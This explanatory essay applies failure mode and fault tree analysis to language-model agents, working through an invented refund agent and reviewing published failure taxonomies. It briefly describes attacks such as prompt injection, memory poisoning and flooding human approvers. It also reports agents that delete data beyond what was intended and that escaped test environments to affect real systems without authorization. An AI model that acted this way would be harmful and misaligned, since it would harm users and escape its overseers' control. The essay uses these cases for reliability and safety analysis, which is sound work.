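# Failure mode and fault tree analysis for systems that contain a language model

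## How failure mode analysis and fault trees work

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis are the two standard methods for working out how a system can fail. In an FMEA, an analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces each one forward to its effect on the system. A fault tree is a diagram that works backward from one unwanted event, such as an engine shutting down in flight, to the combinations of causes that would produce it. Engineers developed both methods for components like valves, amplifiers and rocket motors, whose failures they could list, tell apart and, given enough records, assign probabilities to. The question is how much of the two methods still applies when one of the components is a language model, whose outputs are random, open-ended and dependent on context.

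A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Software then picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats. So the same request can get different answers, and an answer can be almost any text.

An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, which are ordinary programs, over several steps to complete a task. For instance, the model writes a request to look up an order, a program runs the search and adds the result to the model's text, and the model continues from there. The software around the model is called the harness, and it consists of prompts, tools, permissions, checks and logs. A company that rents access to a model can usually change little inside the model, but it controls the harness.

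### Failure mode and effects analysis

FMEA began in the 1940s in the United States military, which wanted more reliable munitions. In 1967 the Society of Automotive Engineers published one of the first procedures from a professional society, for aerospace work. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) replaced two military standards from the 1970s. According to its foreword, the objective is to identify all modes of failure in a design, and the first purpose is to find the catastrophic and critical ones early enough to design them out. Its scope section states, "This standard does not apply to software."

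The procedure itself varies a little from one industry to another. Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, give a generic version in six steps, which a cooling pump can illustrate:

1. The analyst writes down what the system has to do and breaks this into functions. The pump must move a certain amount of water per minute.
2. For each component or function, the analyst lists the failure modes, meaning the distinguishable ways in which it can fail to do what it is for. A bearing in the pump may crack, or it may seize.
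3. For each failure mode, the analyst looks for causes at the level of the part, such as poor lubrication.
4. The analyst traces the effects. The Department of Defense standard separates the effect on the item itself, the effect on the next level up and the effect on the whole system. A seized bearing stops the shaft, the pump delivers no water, and the engine overheats.
5. The team gives each failure mode three scores, normally from 1 to 10: severity (how bad the effect is), occurrence (how likely the mode is) and detection (how hard it is to notice in time). The product of the three is the risk priority number. With invented scores of 8, 3 and 5, the seized bearing gets 8 × 3 × 5 = 120, out of a possible 1,000.
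6. The team proposes actions, and usually starts with the highest numbers.

Analysts use the risk priority number to rank the rows of a worksheet. It is not a probability, and some critics object to the arithmetic behind it.

Where failure records exist, an analyst can put probabilities in the worksheet instead of scores. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), gives the example of a system with two amplifiers in parallel, each with a 0.001 chance of failing. In past use of this type of amplifier, 90% of failures were open circuits, 5% were short circuits and the other 5% were spread over 28 modes, such as a weak signal. If one amplifier fails open, the other keeps working, but a short in either one brings the system down. The analysis cautiously assumes that the 28 other modes do too. That leaves four fatal entries of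 0.00005 each, two per amplifier, for a 0.0002 chance that a single fault causes system failure. Ignoring failure modes and treating any amplifier failure as a system failure would have given 0.002, ten times as much.

In an FMEA, analysts consider faults one at a time, so the amplifier table has no row for both amplifiers failing open together, although that would also silence the system. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a matrix that covers pairs of failures, but they think it is feasible only for systems with few redundant components. They also warn that a team that merely fills in the columns has wasted its time.

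### Fault tree analysis

Fault trees are used to analyse combinations of failures. The method was developed in the American missile and aerospace programmes of the early 1960s. For the Minuteman missile, analysts drew only three trees, one each for inadvertent programmed launch, accidental motor ignition and "fault launch", and found that these gave a complete overview of a complicated system.

NASA was slower to accept the method's probability estimates. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, early in the Apollo project the estimated probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back was unacceptably low. This discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986, and in the meantime it relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods. The nuclear industry turned to probabilistic risk assessment after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979,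 and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued its own fault tree handbook in 1981. According to *PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023), the commission and the Federal Aviation Administration now both require fault trees.

An analyst begins a fault tree by defining the top event, the unwanted event at its head. The definition must give a criterion that somebody could check. If a cooling system needs two of its three pumps to start and run for 12 hours, the top event is that two pumps fail to start or fail to keep running for 12 hours, because "cooling problem" would be too vague to check.

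The analyst next finds only the immediate causes of the top event, because skipping a step can leave causes out. Stamatelatos and colleagues call this thinking small, and their example is a tap that gives no water. The water company may have turned off the supply, but that is several steps away. The immediate causes are that something has blocked the tap or that no water is reaching it. The analyst then looks for the immediate causes of "no water is reaching it", one valve upstream, and continues down the tree in the same way.

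Gates join each event to its causes. Under an OR gate, any one of the causes is enough, as with the tap. An AND gate requires all of them. For example, a spacecraft's electrical bus powered by two fuel cells and a battery loses power only if all three fail. The analyst stops at basic events, which are causes the tree does not break down further. A sensible stopping point is the level where good failure data exist. A valve has over a hundred parts, and a tree that included each of them would need failure probabilities that nobody has. Stamatelatos and colleagues have seen more trees that were too deep than trees that were too shallow.

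A basic event can be a fault in which nothing has broken down. Stamatelatos and colleagues reserve "failure" for a component that does not do its job and use "fault" more widely. If a drawbridge opens because its operator pressed the button at the wrong moment, the bridge has worked as it should, but its opening is still a fault and belongs in the tree.

The same authors call it bad practice to build a fault tree by joining up the rows of a finished FMEA. An FMEA starts from causes that someone has picked instead of working down from the top event, so it may miss some, and it does not show how they combine. It is still a useful check on a properly built tree.

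### The refund agent

A hypothetical online shop uses an agent to handle 10,000 refund requests a day. All numbers in this example are invented. A language model reads the customer's message, looks up the order in a database and proposes a refund. A second instance of the same model reviews the proposal and passes or rejects it. Finally, a rule in the harness refuses any refund above 50 dollars. The top event is that the shop pays a wrong refund, meaning one the customer was not owed.

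The system can issue a wrong refund in two ways. The model may propose one that the reviewing instance approves and that is within the limit, or the database may return the wrong order.

| Symbol | Basic event | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|
| M | The model proposes a wrong refund | 0.02 per request |
| R | The reviewing instance passes a wrong refund | 0.1, measured on planted errors |
| G | A wrong refund is under the 50-dollar limit | 0.05 |
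| D | The database returns the wrong order | 0.00001 per request |

M, R and G are inputs to an AND gate. The output of that gate and D are inputs to an OR gate, so the top event is (M AND R AND G) OR D.

Unlike the other events in the group, G is not a fault. The rule works as its author intended and does not cover small sums. Fault trees represent such a condition with an INHIBIT gate, a special form of AND gate that lets a fault through only if the condition also holds. The arithmetic is the same as for an ordinary AND gate.

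D is like the drawbridge example. The model reads somebody else's order and proposes a refund that would be right for that order, and the reviewing instance, which sees the same record, agrees. The model might notice that the name on the order is wrong and stop, but Stamatelatos and colleagues have a "No Miracles Rule" against counting on this. If a component's normal working passes a fault along, the analyst assumes that the component works normally. The tree is slightly pessimistic because it counts every such mix-up as a payment, although some of the refunds would be over 50 dollars.

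A cut set is any combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event means the rest are no longer enough. Nicoletti and colleagues formalize this by writing 1 for each basic event that has occurred and 0 for each that has not, and a function built from the gates returns 1 if the top event follows. Four basic events have sixteen possible combinations. Nine of them cause a wrong refund: the eight that include D, and the combination of M, R and G without D. Only {M, R, G} and {D} are minimal.

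The list of minimal cut sets is useful even before analysts assign probabilities. A set with a single member, like {D}, identifies a fault that can defeat the system alone. Stamatelatos and colleagues also tell analysts to look for cut sets whose members are of the same kind, such as several identical valves, because one manufacturing defect could make them all fail at once. The failure of several components for one shared reason is called a common-cause failure. {M, R, G} contains two instances of one language model, which could fail together in this way.

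Now the probabilities. For an AND gate with inputs A and B, the general rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If A and B are independent, A's occurrence doesn't change the probability of B, so P(B given A) equals P(B) and the analyst multiplies the separate probabilities. For the refund agent, this gives 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0001.

For an OR gate, the rule is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

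The subtraction removes the cases that the first two terms count twice. When both probabilities are small, this correction is tiny, so analysts normally leave it out and add the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. Stamatelatos and colleagues say this sum is accurate to within 10% if the basic events have probabilities below 0.1. Here the sum is 0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.00011, and the exact probability is lower by 0.000000001.

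At 10,000 requests a day, a probability of 0.00011 gives about 1.1 wrong refunds a day, or about 400 a year. Each is at most 50 dollars, so the total is at most roughly 20,000 dollars a year, which the shop can compare with the cost of a human reviewer.

The tree also shows roughly where improvements would help most. {M, R, G} accounts for about 91% of the total, so a perfect database would prevent one wrong refund every ten days. If the reviewing instance passed everything, the total would rise to 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.00001 = 0.00101, or about ten wrong refunds a day. On these numbers the reviewer prevents nine wrong refunds a day, which the shop could compare with the cost of running it.

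### Where the probabilities come from

For hardware, the usual starting point is a failure rate per hour, λ. The standard assumption is that λ stays constant. This in turn assumes that the component does not age, and that early testing has already weeded out the specimens with manufacturing defects. What remains are failures that strike at random, and the probability that a component fails within t hours is

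P = 1 − e^(−λt),

which is close to λt whenever λt is below 0.1. In the data that NASA assembled for the Space Shuttle, a burst disk in an auxiliary power unit has an external leakage rate of 0.0000255 per hour. Over 217.5 hours of exposure that makes a probability of about 0.0055. NASA's rates came from historical records and from expert judgement, and Stamatelatos and colleagues rank the possible sources of such data. Actual mission data on the component itself come first and standard reliability handbooks last.

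Some failures have no sensible rate per hour. A relief valve, for example, has to lift only when the pressure reaches its limit. For a component like this, the analyst uses a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails on one request drawn from its actual use. The refund agent's 0.02 is one such probability. It depends on the operational profile, which is the probability distribution over the kinds of request that a system receives. A shop that sells mostly shoes and a shop that sells mostly concert tickets could run the same model and measure quite different values of M.

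### Five assumptions

Five assumptions stand behind the worksheet, the tree and the 1.1 wrong refunds a day.

The first is that an analyst can tell failure modes apart. The amplifier's split of 90%, 5% and 5% is meaningful because two engineers would sort the same dead amplifiers into the same categories. A fault tree is stricter, since each event in it either happens or does not, and Stamatelatos and colleagues admit that a valve that opens partway is awkward to model. For the refund agent, somebody has to decide whether a proposal counts as M. That is easy when the customer never paid, but harder when the parcel came a day late and the returns policy leaves late parcels to the clerk's discretion.

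Failure rates must also be stable, because a probability measured last month is useful only if it still holds next month. Hardware with a constant failure rate λ meets this condition as long as nobody changes the component or its surroundings. The refund agent's 0.02 comes from one version of the model, one prompt and one operational profile. If any of these changes, the shop cannot assume that the number still holds.

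The analyst must also know how the failures depend on each other, though they need not be independent. A fault tree can handle failures that tend to occur together if someone can supply the probability of B given A. The refund agent's R looks like such a probability because the shop measured it on wrong refunds, but its staff had planted those refunds based on their own idea of a mistake. The tree needs the probability that the reviewing instance passes a wrong refund *that the model itself proposed*. If the reviewer shared all of the model's blind spots, R would in effect be 1, and the shop would be back at ten wrong refunds a day despite having measured R as 0.1.

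The fourth assumption is that accidents come from component failures. An FMEA has to start from a component failing to do its job, and Shefa and Topcu consider it ill-suited to accidents that arise from unforeseen interactions between parts. Fault trees are slightly less restricted because they can include events in which everything works as designed, as the drawbridge and the 50-dollar rule show, but the analyst has to think of those events first.

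Finally, the list must be complete enough that what it leaves out is negligible. In the amplifier example, the analysts could count 28 leftover modes, assign them 5% of all failures in total and assume the worst. A fault tree has no such allowance for omitted faults. It includes only the faults that its analyst judges realistic, and any others add nothing to the total. For example, if the refund agent pays a correct refund twice, the customer gets money that the shop did not owe, but no event in the tree represents this. Stamatelatos and colleagues treat a very low result, of one in a billion or less, as a sign that the analyst has missed more likely routes to the top event. Their ground rules also tell analysts to leave out human errors of commission, in which a person does something unforeseen, because analysts using current methods would have to consider "an almost unlimited scope of actions".

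## What counts as a failure mode of a language model

An FMEA starts from a list of failure modes, so somebody has to identify a language model's failure modes before an analyst can enter the model in a worksheet. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical engineering, defines a failure mode in its online vocabulary, Electropedia, as the "manner in which failure occurs" and a failure as a "loss of ability to perform as required". Both definitions depend on a requirement, so nobody can list the ways a component fails without knowing what it is supposed to do.

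A failure mode is different from its cause and its effect. In the cooling pump, poor lubrication was a cause, the seized bearing was a failure mode and the overheated engine was an effect. These labels depend on which component the analyst has chosen, because the seized bearing also causes the pump's failure to deliver water. Engineers do not always distinguish the three. A guide from the software company PTC defines a failure mode as the type of defect behind a failure, the consequence of the failure, or the way someone observes it.

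### Why a valve has a short list

A shut-off valve opens or closes on command, so it can fail by not opening or by not closing. It can also move without a command, and because it holds back a fluid, it can leak. *Failure Modes*, a help page from the packaging company Tetra Pak, reproduces entries of this kind from the ISO 14224 standard, such as external leakage and failure to close on demand.

Physical components have short lists of failure modes because physics limits how they can fail. Rust, dirt and a burnt-out motor are different causes, but they can all produce the same failure mode, a valve left shut. A capacitor, which is two conductors with an insulator between them, may fail open, fail short or drift from its proper value, according to *Failure Mode*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE. Engineers list these modes separately because each affects the surrounding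 circuit differently.

Partial failures are harder to classify, but engineers can settle them by convention. The Idaho National Laboratory (INL) helps maintain a database of common-cause failures in nuclear plants. When a test has an acceptable range, the database normally counts a result as a failure only if it is more than 10% outside that range. The 10% threshold was a choice, but because flow rates and pressures are numbers, two engineers applying it to the same test result would record the same thing.

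The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual, gives two reasons for analysing failures instead of successes, both of which are true of a valve: complete failure is usually easier to define than success, and in practice a system has fewer ways to fail than to succeed.

### From software to language models

Ordinary software has no parts that wear out. A program that handles an input correctly once will do so again if the input and the program's internal state are the same. It fails in situations that its programmers handled wrongly, so its failures come from design faults. Electropedia's example of a software failure mode is timeout logic that "times out earlier than required".

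A precise specification can limit the ways a program can fail, even though no physical law does. The refund agent's 50-dollar rule takes a number and returns yes or no, so apart from giving no answer, it can fail only by allowing a refund above 50 dollars or refusing one within the limit.

A language model has neither kind of limit. If the shop's instructions tell it to follow the returns policy and treat customers fairly, the correct output depends on the order, the policy and what the customer wrote three messages ago. Vesely and colleagues' reasons are also weaker here, because a refund request usually has one correct amount and very many wrong ones, and it can be hard to say whether a reply has failed at all.

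### Four difficult cases

If a refund agent writes, "You are entitled to a refund of 40 dollars," the sentence is right for a customer whose parcel never arrived and wrong for one who missed the returns deadline. A technician can find the open circuit in a dead amplifier without knowing where the amplifier came from, but nobody can find the error in this sentence without the rest of the conversation. A shut valve is also faulty only if somebody has commanded it to open, but a valve has two possible commands, while a refund agent has as many as there are conversations.

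The second case is hallucination. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Microsoft's AI red team, uses the word for responses that present incorrect information as fact. In its example, an agent running a laboratory experiment gets a material's melting point wrong, and overheating damages the equipment. The refund agent might invent a delivery date in a polite closing sentence, which would do no harm, or a clause in the returns policy, which could cost the shop money.

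An FMEA needs a severity score for each row. This was simple for the two amplifiers, because each mode always had the same effect. The effect of a hallucination varies with its content, even when the model and its place in the system stay the same. The analyst could score the row by its worst effect, but then hallucination would score very high for almost any agent that can act on its output. The analyst could instead split the row into wrong dates, wrong policy clauses, wrong melting points and so on, but this list has no obvious end.

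An output can also follow the instructions as written and still not be what anyone wanted. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes files still in use because they match the word "old". In another example, from Bryan and colleagues, a user discussing one record in a database table tells the agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. Whether these are failures depends on whether "as required" refers to the wording of the instructions or to the intention behind them.

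If ordinary software meets its written requirement but gives a result nobody wanted, engineers would probably say that the program worked and the requirement was wrong. That answer is less convincing for a language model, since people use models partly because nobody can write down a rule for every case. Whether failures are judged against intentions or written policy also affects the failure probability. If 200 of 10,000 refund proposals go against the shop's intentions but only 150 go against its written policy, the probability M of a wrong proposal is 0.02 by the first standard and 0.015 by the second.

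Finally, the same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next. *Electropedia* notes that a failure is an event that results in a fault of the item. A jammed valve normally stays jammed until somebody repairs it, but a wrong answer leaves a language model's weights unchanged. The model has therefore not lost any ability, and an inspection afterwards would find nothing broken.

Analysts can handle this by treating each request as a separate demand and each wrong output as a failure on that demand. But an average M of 0.02 could then mean either that 2% of requests fail every time or that every request fails 2% of the time. Running the model again would usually produce a correct output in the second case, but never in the first.

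### What published taxonomies classify

Several groups have published lists of failure modes for agents. To be used in an FMEA, each entry should be an observable behaviour of a particular component, and its causes and consequences should go in other columns.

The best-known list of failure modes for multi-agent systems is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They used grounded theory, a method from sociology that builds categories from the data instead of starting with a hypothesis. Six expert annotators worked on 200 traces (records of runs) from seven open-source frameworks. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines each. A run counted as a failure if the system did not achieve the task's objectives.

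| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; being unaware of the conditions for stopping |
| Misalignment between agents | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting in a way that does not match the stated reasoning |
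| Verification | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

To test whether different people would apply the labels in the same way, three annotators independently labelled 15 traces. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For instance, if two annotators would agree on 80% of labels by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed on 97.6%. This is a strong result, although 15 traces are too few to say much about the rarer modes.

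Most of the 14 entries are behaviours that a reader could point to in a trace, which is what an FMEA needs. However, if the harness cuts old messages to save space, losing the conversation history is a cause of what the model does next. "Being unaware of the conditions for stopping" is also an exception, because it is an explanation for what the annotator sees, which is that the agents carry on.

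Other researchers have had some trouble applying the labels. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes three case studies of failures in teams of agents, one of which does not fit any single MAST entry well. The paper gives mode 2.4 as the closest and describes it as agents settling on different interpretations of the same target. In MAST itself, and in *LumiMAS* (2025), which presents a monitoring system for agents, mode 2.4 is withholding information, which is quite different behaviour.

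The same problem appears when models do the labelling. *MAESTRO* (2026), which describes a test suite, reports that three additional models sometimes disagreed about which failure had occurred, even though they were given the same final answers, correct answers and definitions of failure.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations and found its failure modes in successful runs too. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini-3-Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. It can still be a failure mode of the component that does the checking, since a component can fail without causing the system to fail, but counting MAST labels is not the same as counting system failures.

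The list of failure modes also depends on how the system is built. Cemri and colleagues studied agents that shared a workspace, while *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that keep their own private information. Three MAST modes do not arise in the second kind of system (losing the conversation history, resetting the conversation and repeating steps), but some new ones do, such as one agent never discovering what another can do. Even for the same kind of system, the number of modes depends on how finely researchers divide them. An earlier workshop version of MAST, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 modes in four categories.

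Bryan and colleagues state that their Microsoft white paper is the result of a failure mode and effects analysis. They interviewed agent developers outside the company, reviewed existing systems and tried to make some of them fail. They identified 27 failure modes, which they classified by whether they concern safety or security and by whether they are unique to agents or already occurred in other AI systems. They list eight effects separately, such as user harm and denial of service.

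Many of the 27 failure modes are causes. "Incorrect permissions" and "insufficient isolation" are mistakes in setting up the harness. "Memory poisoning" is an attack in which someone plants malicious instructions in the text that an agent stores for later use. Indirect prompt injection is also an attack, in which a document or web page contains text that the model treats as an instruction. Bryan and colleagues consider it potentially the most significant mode, partly because it can lead to others. Hallucination and misinterpretation of instructions are behaviours of the model. "Organizational knowledge loss" is a consequence, and its entry lists "knowledge loss" among its effects.

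The entries also belong to different components. In "human-in-the-loop bypass", an attacker may flood a person with approval requests until the person gets tired and approves a malicious one, so the component that fails is the person. The effects often do not distinguish the modes. Agent impersonation, agent provisioning poisoning, agent flow manipulation and multi-agent jailbreaks all have the same six of the eight possible effects.

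Microsoft has since fixed part of this. According to its *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), the original did not sufficiently separate how an attacker compromises an agent from the attacker's aim of redirecting its goal. The new version adds "goal hijacking" for that aim, along with six other modes, most of which are routes of attack, such as hidden text on a screen that an agent reads. Microsoft describes the list as a tool for threat modelling, and a list of attacks is reasonable for that purpose because testers need to know what to try. For an FMEA, though, the analyst needs to know what the component might do.

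Some of the confusion comes from the definitions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines a failure mode as the "specific mechanism" through which a system can fail, which is close to what PTC's guide calls a failure mechanism. Its six modes for organisations that run several agents include conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors, and communication failures, such as conversations that go round in circles. The list therefore mixes causes of wrong answers with observable behaviour.

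*LumiMAS* treats hallucination as a cause of drifting from the task, alongside prompt injection and memory poisoning, and as a cause of two other MAST modes. Bryan and colleagues list hallucination as a mode. Both classifications can be correct, just as a seized bearing is both a mode and a cause, but an analyst who copied both lists into one worksheet would count the same failure twice.

### Defining modes at the interface

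An analyst can avoid most of these problems by looking only at what reaches the harness and ignoring why the model went wrong. This approach uses guide words, short prompts for ways something can deviate from what was intended. Chemical engineers have long checked plants pipe by pipe using words like "no", "more" and "reverse". For a model's output, four are enough: nothing sent, wrong time, wrong content and not asked for.

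The refund agent's harness either expects a proposal or does not, and a proposal either arrives or does not. If an expected proposal arrives, it is either on time or not, and if it is on time, its content is either right or wrong.

| Situation | Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected, none arrives | Nothing sent | The model returns an empty reply |
| Expected, arrives at the wrong time | Wrong time | The proposal comes after the harness has closed the request |
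| Expected, arrives on time, content wrong | Wrong content | The model proposes 40 dollars for a customer who is owed nothing |
| Expected, arrives on time, content right | None | |
| Not expected, one arrives | Not asked for | The model sends a second proposal for a request that the shop has already paid |
| Not expected, none arrives | None | |

These rows cover every possibility because each question has only two answers, and checking this takes no knowledge of language models. A proposal that is both late and wrong goes under "wrong time" because the question about time comes first. The rows also include the duplicate refund that was missing from the shop's fault tree.

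The guarantee covers only the interfaces the analyst has examined. The refund agent also writes to customers and looks up orders, so each of those interfaces needs its own set of rows. But the interfaces are part of the harness, so the shop can list them by reading its own code.

The weakness of the method is that some of the four modes are much harder to detect than others. Ordinary code can detect an empty reply, a late one, or a proposal for a request that is no longer open, so the shop can count all of these from its logs and block most of them. Wrong content is harder to detect because a wrong proposal has the same form as a right one. *MAESTRO* found that in systems of several agents, a run that ends in a wrong answer often produces no error signal.

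An analyst can divide wrong content further if the output has a fixed structure. A proposal that consists of an order number and an amount can have the wrong order number, or the right order number with an amount that is too high or too low. This list is also exhaustive, and it separates out amounts that are too low, which do not cause the top event. Wrong content in free text cannot be divided this way, because a reply to a customer can be wrong in any sentence and in ways that have nothing to do with numbers.

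The published taxonomies can be useful as lists of possible causes of "wrong content". Prompt injection, a lost conversation history and a misread policy could each lead the model to propose a refund that the customer is not owed. These lists are not logically guaranteed to be complete. The effect of wrong content still varies, although the 50-dollar rule limits it for the refund agent.

The difficulty over intentions also remains. The policy leaves the decision about the parcel that came a day late to the clerk, so the label "wrong content" is not enough to determine whether a 30-dollar refund was right. Somebody at the shop has to read the order and the conversation and decide what the customer was owed.

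## Failure mode worksheets adapted to AI systems

After choosing the failure modes for an FMEA worksheet, the team still has to fill in the causes, effects and scores. Several groups have adapted the worksheet to systems that contain a trained model, but they put different things in its rows: steps in a hospital's workflow, steps in building a model, the behaviour of an agent, or alerts from a running system.

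### A model as one step in a workflow

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) borrows a method from radiation therapy, where clinics already depend on complex machines. The clinic maps the steps of treating a patient, writes an FMEA of those steps, draws a fault tree and then decides which checks to add.

In their example, a model marks possible tumours in a scan, and physicians look at the result before they decide on a treatment. It is not a language model, but the method would treat one in the same way, as a single box in the map. The model's failure mode is a faulty prediction, which has three possible causes:

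| Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Input outside the model's range | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

A model is non-robust if small changes in its input can spoil its output. To show this, the researchers altered a CT image so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and a model trained to outline livers then drew a clearly worse outline. A clinic that buys a model often cannot tell how robust it is, so the researchers assume that it is non-robust and that its errors will go unnoticed. These assumptions give 240, the highest number in the worksheet.

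Mercolli and colleagues tie two of the scores to frequencies. An occurrence score of 1 means the failure happens in fewer than 0.01% of cases, and a 10 means more than 5%. A detection score of 1 means a failure has less than a 0.0001 chance of going unnoticed, and a 10 means more than 0.2. With scales like these, a team can turn a measured rate into a score that someone else can check later.

The scores in this worksheet, though, came from judgement. Mercolli and colleagues call such scores subjective and warn against using theirs as a reference. The worksheet gives an occurrence score of 6 to physicians misreading a scan because of faulty model output, but no more than 3 to any of the three causes of faulty output. These scores are hard to reconcile, because faulty output can't mislead physicians more often than the model produces it.

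In the fault tree, a faulty output leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also fail to notice it, so the two events meet at an AND gate. If the clinic improved the physicians' review enough to lower the detection score from 10 to 4, the row's score would fall from 240 to 96, below three other rows that score 120. The clinic would then depend on that review alone to catch faulty outputs, so the researchers also suggest regularly testing the model in-house on corrupted and deliberately difficult inputs.

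### Dividing up a product

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people at six companies who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Many of them liked the ordered steps of an FMEA. They could easily name failure modes, such as a chatbot giving worse replies to people from poorer areas, but doubted that they could list them all. They also wondered how the method would work for a large language model with no defined application.

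One research scientist found it hard to break a model into functions because "the boundaries are not there anymore" in large models. Another participant, speaking about risk assessment in general, complained that you may not know whether a harm is 10% or 90% likely.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, then tried the method on a product that generates images for artists. They gathered information from 8 people who develop or evaluate such models and from workshops with 15 artists. They wrote three FMEAs and found 22 failure modes in the preparation of training data, 14 in the product's chain of models and 11 in an artist's use of it. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours.

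The chain consisted of a filter for user requests, the image model and a filter for finished images. Rismani and colleagues gave the image model one function, generating 16 images per request, and did not divide it further because its architecture is hard to split into components. For each function, they asked whether it could be lost, work partially, do too much or do something unintended, which is similar to using guide words.

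The scores sometimes ranked failures in a surprising order. In data preparation, having no filter for sensitive records scored 10 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 2 for detection, for a product of 80. A filter that missed some of those records scored 9 × 7 × 5 = 315. A faulty filter is harder to notice than a missing one because it appears to be working.

The team also found a failure mode they had not seen discussed elsewhere. A filter meant to remove non-English text could also remove new English words, or words that only some social groups use, and the finished product would then serve artists from those groups badly.

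### Analysing how a model was built

The FMEA of the training data is a process FMEA, in which each row is a step in making something instead of a part of the finished product. In a car factory, a process FMEA might cover what happens if somebody overtightens a bolt.

*Introducing the ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies failure mode worksheets to the whole development of a machine-learning model, which it divides into an eleven-step pipeline. Five of the six authors work for Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company. Their main product is a filled-in template that, by their description, connects each step to causes of failure and known ways to reduce them. According to the paper, the subject is the development process "rather than the resulting model itself". A follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues), matches the worksheets to the requirements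 of several safety standards, including UL 4600 and ISO 21448.

Applying the worksheet to the development process avoids having to list the failure modes of a neural network, because developers know what steps they took, just as manufacturers do. But a careful process does not guarantee a low failure rate, and the worksheet cannot show the finished model's rate. Someone still has to trace a fault in the training data to something the model does wrong in use.

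The refund shop rents its model, so it couldn't fill in the rows about training. It does have its own small process, which includes writing the prompt, choosing test requests and deciding when to accept a new version of the model. A failure in that process might be a set of test requests with no late parcels, and the effect would be that the shop underestimates the probability of a wrong proposal.

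### The AI-FMEA

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, proposed an FMEA for deployed AI systems, including agents. They sort failures into four levels. The examples in this table are invented for the refund agent.

| Level | What fails | Example | Some suggested controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model, the data or the supporting software gives a wrong, unsupported or late result | The model invents a clause in the returns policy | Source verification, monitoring for drift |
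| 2. Operational loop | The agent picks the wrong tool, skips a check or retries without limit | The agent keeps looking up an order after the database has stopped responding | Validators, rollback, escalation |
| 3. Agentic conduct | The agent's actions break rules on authorization, privacy, honesty or oversight | The agent looks up another customer's address | Minimal permissions, independent gates |
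| 4. Network and governance | Errors spread between agents, or the organisation oversees them badly | The reviewing instance defers to the proposing one | Independent verification, circuit breakers |

A single failure can involve several levels. Pan and colleagues describe cybersecurity evaluations in which agents found a route out of their test environments (level 1), continued past the intended boundary (level 2) and affected real systems without authorization (level 3), while the evaluators' oversight was weak (level 4).

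The worksheet has twelve failure modes. Each has a level or a range of levels, typical causes, signals that could reveal it and engineering controls. Here are seven of them, with one or two entries from each column:

| Failure mode | Typical cause | Detection signal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | New users or policies | Errors on a fixed set of test cases | Targeted re-evaluation |
| Brittleness | Fragile prompts | Large change after a paraphrase | Structured inputs and outputs |
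| Overconfidence | Poor estimates of uncertainty | Errors made with high confidence | Abstaining or escalating |
| Unsound reasoning | Invented premises | Contradictions between repeated runs | Checks on the reasoning before action |
| Unsafe actions | Excess permissions | Attempts at destructive tool calls | Independent gate, rollback |
| Tool failure | Timeouts, changed interfaces | Spikes in tool errors | Circuit breakers |
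| Memory poisoning | No way to resolve conflicting memories | Reuse of outdated information | Filtering what enters memory |

The other five are hallucination, loss of information between agents, harmful group behaviour such as conformity, adversarial content that an agent encounters, and failure to contain an agent during an evaluation. The signals of hallucination are missing citations and contradictions with the sources.

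The signals are probably the most useful part for the refund shop, because its harness could log many of them. For instance, it could run a sample of requests twice and flag any that produce different amounts, although this would miss requests that fail the same way every time.

The table has no column for effects. It also has no severity, occurrence or detection scores, so an analyst can't rank its rows. Both omissions are understandable in a general table, because effects and scores vary between systems. The lack of occurrence scores also fits how Pan and colleagues use public reports of AI incidents. They classify causes from the reports but do not calculate rates, because the reports rarely record how many tasks the systems attempted.

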